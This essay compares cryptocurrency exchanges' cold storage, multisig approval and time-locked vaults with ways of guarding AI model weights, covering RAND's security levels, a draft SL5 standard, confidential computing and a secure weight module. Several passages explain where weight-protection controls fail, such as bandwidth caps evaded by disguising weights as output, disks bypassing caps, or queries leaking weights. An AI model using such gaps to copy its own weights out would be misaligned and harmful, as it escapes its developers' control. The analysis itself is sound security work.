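A program can do the comparison and isn't subject to fatigue. Rivas and colleagues note that a company could monitor the signatures on Safe's server, and they suggest an internal service that checks transactions against the company's own policies. At Bybit, such a service could have detected that the first signature didn't match the displayed transfer. It would have had to warn the other two signers before they approved, and to run on systems outside Safe's control.

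#### Separate software for each approver

The third proposal is to give the approvers different software, so that one false page can't deceive all of them. If one of the three signers at Bybit had used a program from another supplier, that signer's device would have received the genuine transfer and signed it. The attackers would have had only two of the three signatures their transaction needed, so the contract would have rejected it.

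For a 3-of-6 wallet, this means no more than two signers should rely on any one program. The programs also need separate underlying systems, because two different-looking apps that fetch pending transactions from the same server would both show a false one if somebody altered it there. At Bybit the server had the genuine details, so even two different apps sharing that server would have been enough. Using several programs has drawbacks. The company must maintain them all and train people on each, and an approver who is used to minor differences between them may dismiss a real warning as a quirk.

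Bybit could have achieved something similar by running its own copy of Safe's page from checked source code. The attackers' change to Safe's storage would then never have reached the signers. A simpler measure is to make the browser refuse any JavaScript file that doesn't match a known fingerprint, but this would have worked only if the attackers couldn't edit the page containing the fingerprint. They had broken into the storage for Safe's website, so they could probably have edited both the file and the page.

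Hong Kong now requires dedicated computers for approvers, and Trail of Bits recommends them. They protect a signer against infected email or a bad download, but they would have made no difference in the Bybit theft, because a dedicated computer that opened Safe's website on 21 February would still have received the altered code.

#### When the device itself is false

Readable signing and hash checks both depend on the hardware wallet's screen. In October 2026, thieves stole $86 million to $93 million from more than 300 Ledger wallets. According to White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, Ledger said the devices seemed to have come from CryptoBilis, a Southeast Asian reseller, and that at least one contained an unauthorised implant. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and an antenna, which captured the owner's seed phrase and sent it to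 the thieves over a mobile network.

These owners lost their keys and weren't deceived about a transaction. But someone who can add a chip to a device can perhaps also change what it displays, leaving the approver without a trustworthy screen. A company can reduce this risk by buying directly from manufacturers and, as with the Coldcard flaw, by using devices from more than one of them.

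## Limits that the vault enforces itself

Three valid signatures were enough to hand over Bybit's whole wallet, because its contract would run any instruction that enough signers had approved. A wallet can instead have built-in limits that make it reject some requests no matter who has signed them. It might send coins only to a few listed addresses, only up to a daily maximum, and only after a wait during which somebody can cancel. These limits would slow or stop a thief who had all the transfer keys.

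An exchange can also put such limits in its own software, but an intruder who controls that software may be able to bypass them. This seems to have happened at Binance, which said, according to The Korea Times, that the stolen money left without passing through the normal approval controls. On Ethereum, the contract that holds the coins can include the limits. All the computers on the network then enforce them, so breaking into the exchange doesn't turn them off.

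### A wallet that can do very little

Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum*, which accompanied a 2025 conference talk by its engineering director Benjamin Samuels, contrasts two functions. The first takes any address and any instruction, and runs the instruction once the multisig approves. Many wallets have a function like this, and Trail of Bits advises exchanges not to store funds in those wallets. The second can only send a token to a hot wallet. It first checks that the request came from the right group of signers, that the receiving address is on an allowlist, that the amount is within a rate limit, and that a delay has passed.

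A cold wallet's allowlist could be limited to the exchange's own hot and warm wallets. Someone who stole the transfer keys could then only refill the hot wallet, and would also need the hot wallet's key to take the coins.

For the rate limit, Trail of Bits recommends a "bucket", as used by Chainlink's service for moving tokens between blockchains. Suppose the bucket holds up to 100 units and refills at 100 a day. Each transfer uses up some of what is in it, and the contract rejects any transfer larger than the amount left. After a quiet day, the exchange can move 100 units at once. So can a thief, who could then take nearly 100 more as the bucket refills over the next 24 hours, which makes the real maximum for the first day almost double the daily rate. Trail of Bits would set the limit according to how much loss the exchange could reimburse and how often it needs its cold storage. (AI developers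 can cap the bandwidth out of a data centre for a similar reason.)

The time lock is the delay between approving a transfer and carrying it out. While a transfer is waiting, a monitoring program can compare it with the transfers the exchange expects, and staff can cancel it if it doesn't match.

### Separating transfers from rule changes

Exchanges grow and replace their hot wallets, so somebody has to be able to adjust the limits and edit the allowlist. If the people who make transfers could also do this, a thief with their keys would remove the limits first. Trail of Bits therefore proposes two groups of signers. An operations group (for example, 2-of-3) makes transfers within the rules, and a configuration group (for example, 4-of-7) changes the rules. Neither group can do the other's job. The configuration group rarely needs its keys, so its members can keep them in distant places. The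 operations group exposes its keys more often because it uses them for every refill.

Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) adds two guardians. One can cancel a request that is waiting in the time lock, and the other can pause the whole system. Because they can only stop actions, both can act without delay, and a single key may be enough for the first. Trail of Bits expects pausing to become less useful, since attackers increasingly submit transactions through private channels that hide them until they take effect. Cancelling doesn't have this problem, because requests must wait in the contract, where they are publicly visible, before they can take effect.

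The same article ranks systems on four levels: a single key, an ordinary multisig, time locks with separate roles, and a system in which nobody has administrative power. An exchange's cold wallet can't reach the fourth level, because somebody must be able to send the money back to customers.

Trail of Bits compares what an attacker would gain from an ordinary multisig and from a wallet with these limits:

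| What the attacker has | Ordinary multisig | Wallet with built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer keys | Everything | Up to the daily limit, and only to listed addresses |
| Rule-changing keys | Everything | Control of the rules, but no coins without also controlling a listed address |
| Both sets of keys | Everything | An amount limited by the delay and the rate limits |
| A bug in the contract | Not applicable | Depends on the bug |

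With any of the stolen keys, the loss may be zero if the guardian cancels in time.

These conclusions come from a design, and nobody tested them by attacking a working wallet. Trail of Bits also sells design reviews. But it points out that lending and staking services on Ethereum, such as Aave, Compound Finance and Lido, already use time locks and separate roles, and that services holding billions of dollars have relied on these patterns for years. This is good evidence that the controls are practical, though it doesn't show how many thefts they have stopped.

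Some entries in the table are also open to question. An ordinary multisig on Ethereum is a contract, so it can have bugs too. An attacker with the rule-changing keys and a listed address couldn't order a transfer, and would presumably have to wait for a routine refill or trick the operations group into making one. The entry for both sets of keys is true only until a change to the rules takes effect.

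### How much a thief gets before anyone notices

Suppose a cold wallet holds 10,000 units, caps transfers at 100 units a day, and delays each transfer by 24 hours. A thief who has the transfer keys and controls a listed address, perhaps the hot wallet, requests 100 units immediately and another 100 every 24 hours. When the exchange notices, its guardian cancels all pending transfers. The table shows the losses for this wallet and for wallets that lack one or both limits. It counts a transfer due at the moment of discovery as lost.

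| Theft noticed after | Cap and delay | Cap only | Delay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 days | 200 | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 days | 600 | 700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the exchange notices the theft after six hours, the first transfer still has 18 hours to wait, so the exchange loses nothing. If it notices after two days, transfers have already gone through at hours 24 and 48. If it takes six days, as Sky Mavis did with the Ronin theft, the thief has 6% of the coins.

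The delay prevents the whole loss if the exchange notices within a day. If it takes longer, the delay saves only one day's worth of coins, and the loss is limited mostly by the cap. But the cap only slows the loss. At 100 units a day the wallet would be empty after 100 days, and Mt. Gox went more than two years without discovering what it had lost.

A thief could also stay under the cap by draining the hot wallet slowly, as at Mt. Gox. Each refill from the vault would be within the limits, so the exchange still needs to reconcile its accounts.

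Trail of Bits considers a time lock worthless unless someone monitors the queue. It cites the theft from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose one-day delay could have prevented the loss if anyone had been checking.

### Vaults on Bitcoin

Bitcoin's rules can require several signatures and enforce a delay, but they cannot directly limit which addresses coins may go to. Researchers call such a restriction a covenant, and they have looked for ways to build one because it would allow a vault. OpenSats' *Vaults* describes a vault as turning a stolen key "from an instant loss into a security incident with response time".

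*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes how to get this effect under Bitcoin's existing rules by signing transactions in advance and then destroying the keys. A set of offline devices generates new keys and an address for the deposit. The owner's computer drafts two transactions. The first starts a withdrawal, and the second sends the coins from that withdrawal to a recovery wallet, whose keys are kept in several secure places. The devices sign both transactions, store copies of the signed transactions and delete the keys. The owner sends coins to the address only after the keys are deleted.

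From then on, nobody can sign anything new for those coins. They can move only if someone broadcasts the first transaction. After that, the owner's everyday wallet can spend them once the delay has passed, or the second transaction can send them to the recovery wallet immediately. The delay begins when the withdrawal does, so even coins that have been in the vault for years have to wait.

During the delay, a "watchtower" checks for withdrawals the owner didn't start. It consists of several computers that follow the Bitcoin network, and only one of them has to be working. Depending on the design, it either warns the owner or broadcasts the recovery transaction itself. The devices signed that transaction beforehand, so nobody has to open the recovery wallet to rescue the coins.

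Swambo and colleagues examine what a thief could do with each part of the vault. A thief who steals the stored transactions can start withdrawals, but only to the owner's wallets. A thief with the keys to the everyday wallet would do better to wait until the owner makes a withdrawal, then spend those coins as soon as the delay ends. The owner notices when the payment fails and can send everything else to the recovery wallet, so the thief gets only one withdrawal.

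For this reason they recommend dividing the coins among many vaults. Bishop (2020), in *On-chain vaults prototype*, gives the same reason for splitting coins into separately locked portions. If 10,000 units were divided equally among 100 vaults and withdrawals were made one at a time, the thief in this example would get 100 units.

A thief with both the stored transactions and the everyday keys could steal one withdrawal and start all the others at once, hoping to overwhelm the recovery. The owner should still lose only one vault if the watchtower works and the delay is long enough. If the thief can also disable the watchtower, the owner may lose all the vaults.

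Unlike in the Ethereum design, the network doesn't enforce a daily cap on the basic Bitcoin vault. Anyone with the stored transactions can start all 100 withdrawals on the same day, so the cap is a policy that the owner follows and the watchtower checks. In his thesis, Swambo later proposed Ajolote, a system in which watchtowers can enforce a rate limit or allow withdrawals only at certain hours. He describes it as a theoretical design that nobody had implemented.

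Swambo also discusses a variant by the developer Jeremy Rubin that does fix the rate of withdrawal, using a chain of transactions that each release a set share of the balance after a wait. A chain of 100 daily steps would release 100 of the 10,000 units a day. But the owner has to choose the schedule in advance, and Swambo objects that the owner's needs and the price of Bitcoin can change quickly.

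Deleting keys has its own problems. A compromised device may keep a copy, and a thief who recovers enough of the keys can bypass the vault. If the deposit address requires signatures from all the devices, a single successful deletion prevents this. An auditor who wasn't involved at the start has no proof that any keys were deleted. If the owner loses every copy of the stored transactions, the coins are permanently lost. Swambo and colleagues therefore favour keeping many copies of the transactions, since a stolen copy is usually only a nuisance.

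A change to Bitcoin's rules could make deletion unnecessary. The OP_VAULT proposal would have done this specifically for vaults, but Spark's *BIP-345 OP_VAULT* reports that a more general proposal replaced it in May 2025.

### The price of delay

Limits slow down the owner as well as the thief. Suppose frightened customers ask the exchange in the example for 2,000 units, and it has 200 in its hot wallet. At 100 a day, the vault would need 18 days to supply the rest. By then the delay might have convinced more customers to leave.

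The experience of the South Korean exchange Upbit gives some idea of the disruption such limits can cause. After thieves took about $30 million from one of its hot wallets in November 2025, Upbit raised the share of customers' assets it keeps offline from about 98% to about 99%. Bitcoinist's *Upbit Shifts Nearly All Assets to Cold Storage* reports analysts' warnings that such a small hot balance could slow withdrawals when markets are volatile. When Upbit suspended withdrawals after the theft, the gap between Korean and foreign prices widened sharply because traders couldn't move coins to close it. A daily cap would probably cause less disruption than this complete suspension did.

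A bigger bucket lets more out in a crisis, but it also increases how much a thief can take at once. An emergency override would be worse, because a thief with the right keys could declare an emergency.

A delay can also hinder a rescue. On the day of its theft, Bybit moved most of its remaining funds out of Safe's wallets, which a 24-hour delay and a tight cap would have prevented. The Bitcoin vault handles this better because its recovery path has no delay or cap and can send coins to only one place. An Ethereum wallet could have a similar path. But the recovery keys then become the most valuable ones to steal. Swambo and colleagues describe how an attacker who already controls the recovery wallet might fool the watchtower into reporting a theft, so that the owner hurriedly sends all the coins there.

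### Guardians and faulty code

Anyone who can cancel a theft can also cancel a legitimate withdrawal. A dishonest guardian, or a thief with the guardian's key, could block an exchange's withdrawals and perhaps demand a ransom. In the Bitcoin design, someone who steals the recovery transactions can do much the same by sending each withdrawal to the recovery wallet as soon as the owner starts it.

Revault, a vault system for companies, needs every participant's signature to set up a vault, so any one of them can obstruct the others. Its announcement on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist describes this as an accepted limitation, with companies expected to settle such disputes outside Bitcoin, for example through legal contracts. That may be enough when the guardian is an employee or a supplier whom the exchange can sue, but it won't help against an anonymous thief. The exchange can instead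 let the configuration group replace a guardian, as long as the guardian can't cancel the replacement. A freeze is probably the lesser risk for most exchanges, since it can end and a theft usually can't be undone.

The limits are also code, so they can have bugs. Trail of Bits concedes that extra roles, multisigs and time locks make mistakes more likely, and recommends simple contracts and thorough testing. Hong Kong's regulator ruled out smart contracts for cold wallets, so a licensed exchange there can't use the Trail of Bits design and has to enforce its allowlist on its own air-gapped machines. This avoids bugs in contracts that anyone on the internet can probe, but the allowlist no longer protects the coins if someone gets control of those machines or the keys inside them. For a contract as small as the one Trail of Bits describes, enforcement by the whole network seems to be better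 protection. The regulator's rule is easier to defend for the flexible contracts that exchanges had been using.

### Changing the rules first

The most serious objection is that a thief can remove the limits before taking the money. This happened on 1 April 2026 at Drift, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), published two days later by the security company BlockSec, reconstructs the theft from the public ledger and Drift's own timeline. Drift had limits on withdrawals, but any two of the five members of its Security Council could change them with immediate effect. According to Halborn, another security company, the council had removed its time locks a few days earlier.

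BlockSec found no sign that the attacker stole keys. Two council members seem to have signed harmful transactions without understanding them, though Drift had not yet fully explained how this happened. A signature on Solana normally expires within minutes, but the attacker used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, to collect signatures in March and save them for later. Those signatures became useless when Drift changed the council's membership on 27 March, but the attacker apparently had new ones by 30 March.

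On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attacker submitted the saved transactions and became the platform's administrator. Drift called this a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The attacker then made the platform accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, inflated the token's price and relaxed the withdrawal limits. Roughly $285 million left the platform in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

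Separating transfers from rule changes would not have helped Drift much by itself, because the attacker had the signatures that controlled the rules. A delay on rule changes would have given the council time to notice the takeover and cancel it. The length of delay needed depends on how quickly the exchange notices problems.

In the earlier example, suppose the thief has both sets of keys and rule changes also take 24 hours. On the first day, the thief asks to raise the cap to 10,000 units. When the new cap takes effect 24 hours later, the thief requests everything, and the wallet is empty at hour 48. An exchange that notices after two days has lost 10,000 units instead of 200. If rule changes take seven days, an exchange that notices on the sixth day loses only 600, because its guardian can cancel the new cap before it takes effect.

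Only changes that loosen the rules need to wait this long. Lowering a cap or removing an address from the allowlist can take effect immediately, since a thief gains little from it. The contract can also reject approvals older than a day or so, to stop an attacker from saving up signatures as the Drift attacker did.

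## How model weights are guarded now

Cryptocurrency exchanges could design their limits by studying thefts recorded on a public ledger. AI developers have no such record, so they rely mostly on experts' judgements about what an attacker could do. Several groups have turned those judgements into recommendations that are much stricter than anything developers say they do today. Outsiders have verified very little of what developers say.

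### RAND's five security levels

Most of the recommendations build on RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should also stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal gangs and dishonest employees. SL4 adds most routine operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 adds most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

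The rules on storing weights become stricter at each level. At SL2, a developer gathers every copy onto a small number of monitored systems. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other controls, since a thief can ignore a well-guarded copy if another is badly guarded. At SL3, several people must approve sensitive access, and authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. This disrupts work less than it might seem to, because most people who work with a model need its answers rather than the file. The software does a similar job to a hardware wallet, which signs payments without revealing the key. But the software runs on a server, and an intruder who takes over that server may be able to read the file directly.

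At SL4, the storage is isolated further, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. At SL5, the RAND level closest to a checkpoint vault, the developer keeps all weights that aren't in production use on a completely isolated network. The transfer rules are strict enough that even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room.

SL5 also rules out any backup method of recovering a lost key. This removes a route for thieves, but a developer that lost its key could lose a checkpoint for good, much as Prime Trust lost its wallet. By contrast, a separate list of controls from RAND recommends regular backups of weights, partly as a defence against theft. That reasoning seems wrong, because each backup is another copy for a thief to find. The list also recommends hash checks to detect tampering and a central inventory of models in production. That inventory would leave out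 retired and abandoned checkpoints, which are the best suited to a vault.

The experts RAND interviewed agreed less about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, and others called this unnecessary or impractical.

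### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn RAND's top security level into specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips, so that developers could switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. The assumed attacker has up to $1 billion, several years and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

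Under the draft, developers would train, study and run their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The machines that read the weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves" within that network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that staff have tested and signed.

Staff could move a checkpoint out of an enclave only on encrypted physical media, such as a disk, because a hardware cap makes the network connection too slow for a file that large. Checkpoints also have to travel between sites by disk, because enclaves at different sites can't connect to each other directly. Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by building the approvals into software.

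The bandwidth cap doesn't apply to a disk, and a disk that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. Only the encryption, the two approvers and whoever guards the disk therefore protect a complete checkpoint. The dual-authorisation rule covers who must approve and how to enforce it, but not what the approvers see when they do. Two people could follow the rule and still release the wrong file, as Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction.

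Thiergart and colleagues call their network "air-gapped", but they use the term more loosely than exchanges do, because the network can join data centres and offices in several cities over encrypted links. By an exchange's standards, a checkpoint stored on it is a hot copy on a private network. An outsider would first have to get onto that network, but could then try to reach the enclaves from a compromised computer in any connected office. Keeping an unused checkpoint on an encrypted disk in a guarded safe would be closer to cold storage and seems compatible with the draft.

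The rules protect only models that the developer itself designates as needing SL5. A developer could perhaps remove that designation from an old checkpoint once newer models overtake it, even if it could still help a criminal or a hostile state.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that the disk rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One workaround they mention is to carry each day's updates between sites on physical media. They also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

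### Limiting how fast data can leave

A cap on outbound data slows the theft of model weights because the files are large. A language model's useful output is mostly text, which is small, so a connection can be fast enough to deliver answers but too slow for a thief to copy the weights in any useful time. If hardware enforces the cap, it works even when nobody has noticed the thief.

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if the file is much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption, and they have not yet chosen a number for the cap. If a model takes up two terabytes and each user receives 1,000 words a day, or about 6 kilobytes, a million users receive 6 gigabytes a day, and the weights equal almost a year of output. With 100 million users, daily output rises to 600 gigabytes, and the weights equal little more than three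 days of output. A cap loose enough for that service would let a thief who could disguise the weights as answers take the whole file within days or weeks.

The cap therefore works better for a model used by a small research team than for a popular chatbot. An idle checkpoint doesn't need to output anything, so its cap can be zero, which amounts to storing it offline.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether developers could adopt this control without much harm to legitimate use, and some thought it both ineffective and very disruptive. Each side may be right about a different kind of use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest making a low cap easier to work with by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out summaries instead of full results. Because thieves may be able to compress the weights, a developer should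 also base the cap on their compressed size.

### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules called the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights and an allowlist of the programs that may run on certain computers. It also describes limits on outbound data, which Anthropic called preliminary. The company's systems can detect and block unusual traffic that might be a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed. In 2025 the limits still depended heavily on detection, unlike the hardware cap in the SL5 draft.

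These measures mainly target non-state attackers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the relevant part of Anthropic's policy. The policy covered criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and states' less targeted attacks, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. That puts the ASL-3 Standard roughly at RAND's SL3, two levels below what Thiergart and colleagues propose.

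Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company commits to keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The controls in the 2025 announcement apply to weights in general, and none specifically addresses taking idle checkpoints offline.

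In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind proposes giving people access to weights only if they need it, and only for as long as they need it. Staff must prove their identity with more than a password, such as a physical security key as well. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it, looking for unusual behaviour and permissions it can remove. Access that expires automatically would have helped at Ronin, where the attacker got the fifth signature through a permission that nobody had revoked.

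*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists, reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for the company's riskiest models. Confidential computing protects weights while a computer is using them.

Most public information about OpenAI's storage comes from press reports, which in 2025 described offline storage and restrictions on network connections. Offline storage is the measure most like a cold wallet, but it isn't clear how many old checkpoints it covers, and OpenAI could stop using it because it never promised to continue. OpenAI has publicly called for chips that protect AI computations, according to Gekker and colleagues, and is working with Microsoft on systems that use them.

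### What outsiders have verified

Two-party authorisation at an AI developer is much harder to check than a multisig wallet, whose rules and signatures are public. The approval system runs on the developer's own machines, so the public has to trust the developer or an auditor. Gekker and colleagues note that the field has no agreed procedures for auditing AI security, so regulators have no way to check compliance and developers have no way to demonstrate it. Commercial testers can imitate criminals and some state hackers, but none can fully imitate the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

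The post on LessWrong disputes that Anthropic meets even its own ASL-3 Standard. The public evidence can't settle the matter because it is mostly a list of controls rather than test results. Anthropic's current policy provides for external review of its risk reports, which could help if the reviewers can examine the systems as well as the documents.

There is outside support for a narrower claim, that Amazon, which rents computers to AI developers, limits what its own staff can reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a third party's verification of these controls. This matters because a developer that rents computers also has to worry about the provider's employees. The verification doesn't cover how the developer handles its other copies of the weights.

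The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading developers doesn't reach SL5. This is an informed judgement from people who work with the developers, not an audit. It is consistent with what developers say themselves, since Anthropic's ASL-3 controls don't aim for SL5.

The experts in this field are also a small, connected group. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 report and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda. An employee of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, co-wrote the RAND report, and three of the company's employees co-wrote the agenda. The company also wrote its guide to confidential computing with Anthropic. It sells security testing to AI developers, so it could profit from the agenda's recommendation of more testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for its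 effects. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who had never worked together.

### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect model weights in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Running a model consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for calculating with encrypted numbers aren't yet practical for large models.

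Confidential computing limits where the decrypted weights can appear. Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the computer's operating system can't read. The encrypted weights go to the machine first. The hardware calculates hashes of the program in the sealed area, then signs an attestation, a document containing those hashes and a fresh public key. A key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the server encrypts the key for the weights with the fresh public key and sends it back. Only the program in the sealed area can decrypt that key, which it then uses to decrypt the weights.

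A hardware wallet works similarly, using the secret inside a closed device and releasing only the result. The attestation also addresses a problem Safe had, where the code that ran wasn't the code auditors had read. An altered program would have different hashes, and the key server would refuse it. But matching hashes don't prove the approved program is harmless. Somebody still has to audit its source code and confirm that the running version comes from that source.

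If the key server is an ordinary cloud service, a thief with the developer's administrator account can edit its rules and grant themselves the key, much as the thief at Drift changed the rules before taking the money. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore wants the key generated and kept inside the sealed area. In some current systems that area has no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of a machine that must never switch off. This might be tolerable for a model in daily use, but a power cut could destroy the only key to a checkpoint in long-term storage.

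For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when somebody needs to decrypt the weights. They call this state "cold". Of the measures in these documents, it is probably the most like an exchange's cold storage, because it takes a small key offline rather than a file of several terabytes. A thief who had copied the encrypted checkpoint could not use it while the server was disconnected. However, disconnecting the server again doesn't remove weights that the sealed area has already decrypted.

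The method also protects only the copies that go through it. If a developer trains a model on ordinary machines, unencrypted weights remain there afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a sealed area too. Their guide does not cover backups, though they warn that insecure ones could defeat the protection.

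RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, and most of the effort goes into running finished models rather than protecting checkpoints during training. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their isolation, and that commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak the weights.

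### A sealed module for weights

The 2026 agenda includes a proposal for a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. Confidential computing protects one area of a general-purpose computer, but a flaw in any of dozens of other components can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, couldn't run ordinary programs, and would accept only a few fixed requests, mainly to run the model. In one design, the weights would go into memory that accepts data only once. Fixed pathways, built to stop weight data from leaking, would be the only connection between that memory and the area that handles inputs and outputs. If someone tries to open the device, it should detect the attempt and erase its contents.

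The SWM is the closest proposal to a hardware wallet, or to the hardware security modules that large custodians use, but it would be much harder to build. Those devices contain fairly simple chips, while an SWM would need the power of a full AI processor inside a tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing a case able to resist the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete device to take several years. They suggest it should slow the model by less than 10%.

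A model uses the same weights for every answer, whereas a hardware wallet uses a fresh random number for every ECDSA signature, so someone who collects signatures gets a new unknown with every new equation. Better engineering alone won't remove this difference. If a toy model multiplies two inputs by two secret weights and adds the results, a thief could submit the inputs (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and the two answers would be the weights. Large models don't reveal their weights nearly as easily, but distillation works because their answers carry information about them.

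Gekker and colleagues suggest reducing that information by returning only the most likely words without their exact probabilities, hiding the model's reasoning, and adding a little noise. The device could also look for suspicious patterns of questions. Decades of research have established what hardware security modules can safely reveal, but Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable research exists for AI models.

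A developer would still need the vault even with a finished SWM. If the weights can never leave the device, the developer needs another copy to load into a replacement when the device fails, just as the owner of a hardware wallet needs a written recovery phrase. A thief would probably look for that copy first.

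## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The case for storing idle checkpoints the way exchanges store most of their keys runs roughly as follows:

1. Coins and model weights are both digital, valuable and attractive to thieves who work for states.
2. Offline custody reduced one kind of theft from exchanges, in which an intruder reaches a key over a network.
3. Offline custody should therefore reduce the same kind of theft from AI developers.

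The conclusion seems sound for a checkpoint with no copies on any connected machine. It is much weaker for a model in use, and the ways exchanges notice and repair a loss hardly apply to model weights.

### Who has made the comparison

Published versions of the comparison are brief, and some come from companies with something to sell. Stormy AI, for example, writes on its blog that weights are increasingly seen as assets "similar to private keys in cryptocurrency". It also ranks them as the most valuable digital asset after Bitcoin, which compares them to the coins rather than the keys. The difference matters because an exchange locks up its keys, while the coins are recorded on a public blockchain.

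Chainscore Labs' *The Cost of Centralized Control Over AI Model Weights* describes a central server full of weights as a "Mt. Gox for AI intelligence". Chainscore Labs objects to one company holding everything and is concerned about takedowns and high prices as well as theft. Spreading a model over more hosts would make it harder to shut down, but every host with a full copy would be another place to steal it from.

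*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an academic survey, argues that cryptocurrency technologies suit some of AI's security problems remarkably well. Its framework for protecting data throughout a model's life relies on trusted computing, which includes sealed areas inside processors.

RAND compiled a list of real attacks to show that methods a weight thief might use have worked elsewhere. Three targeted people's cryptocurrency. A criminal ring took $400 million from 50 Americans by SIM swapping, which means getting a phone company to move a victim's number to the thief's phone. A malicious software package discovered in 2022 replaced a user's wallet address with the attacker's when the user copied it. Another, in 2018, stole bitcoins and wallet keys for nearly two months, while people downloaded the software containing it 8 million times. RAND files these under stolen credentials and compromised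 suppliers. It draws no lesson from them about cold storage, and its list includes none of the large exchange thefts.

### The thieves may want different things

The evidence that states steal coins is strong, since 11 governments blame North Korea for well over a billion dollars of thefts in 2025 alone. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights, so the belief that states want them is based on expert judgement. That judgement is reasonable, but a state would probably want weights and coins for different reasons.

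Stolen coins are easier to sell than access to a stolen model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country such as Russia would struggle to sell access because it lacks the AI chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows a possible exception for a leading model that the public can't otherwise use. A state that steals weights is therefore more likely to use them itself, perhaps for cyberattacks or to help its own developers catch up.

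Such a state may also be more willing to work through insiders. The exchange thefts that investigators have traced in detail happened mostly over networks, so they are weak evidence of how well a vault resists a recruited employee. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. They can pose as supporters of a cause the employee believes in, such as more openness at AI companies. RAND also cites a physical attack on a data facility in Chicago, where robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment in the fourth break-in there in two years.

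### How much cold storage helped exchanges

Offline custody probably prevents some thefts, because an intruder who has only a network connection can't copy a key from a device that has none. In the thefts from Coincheck, Ronin and Mt. Gox, the keys or the machines that signed with them were online. At Bybit, the thieves got signatures without taking any keys. The Coldcard thieves obtained keys to wallets that may never have been online by guessing them.

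It is much harder to say how much theft cold storage has prevented, because the published figures cover only thefts that succeeded. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s new cybersecurity push has a lesson for crypto* cites TRM Labs, an analysis company, which counted nearly 150 thefts worth $2.87 billion in 2025. Attacks on keys, wallet systems, privileged access and signing pages made up $2.2 billion of that. The total itself is uncertain, since 3L3C's *AI Defense Lessons From DPRK’s $2B Crypto Theft*, a marketing page, repeats an estimate of more than $3.4 billion.

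A list of robbed exchanges can make cold storage look riskier than hot wallets even when it is safer. Suppose 100 exchanges keep 98% of their coins offline and ten keep everything in hot wallets, and in one year thieves rob six of the first group and three of the second. Two thirds of the victims used cold storage, but the risk was 6% for exchanges that used it and 30% for those that didn't. Calculating the real rates requires also counting the exchanges that weren't robbed.

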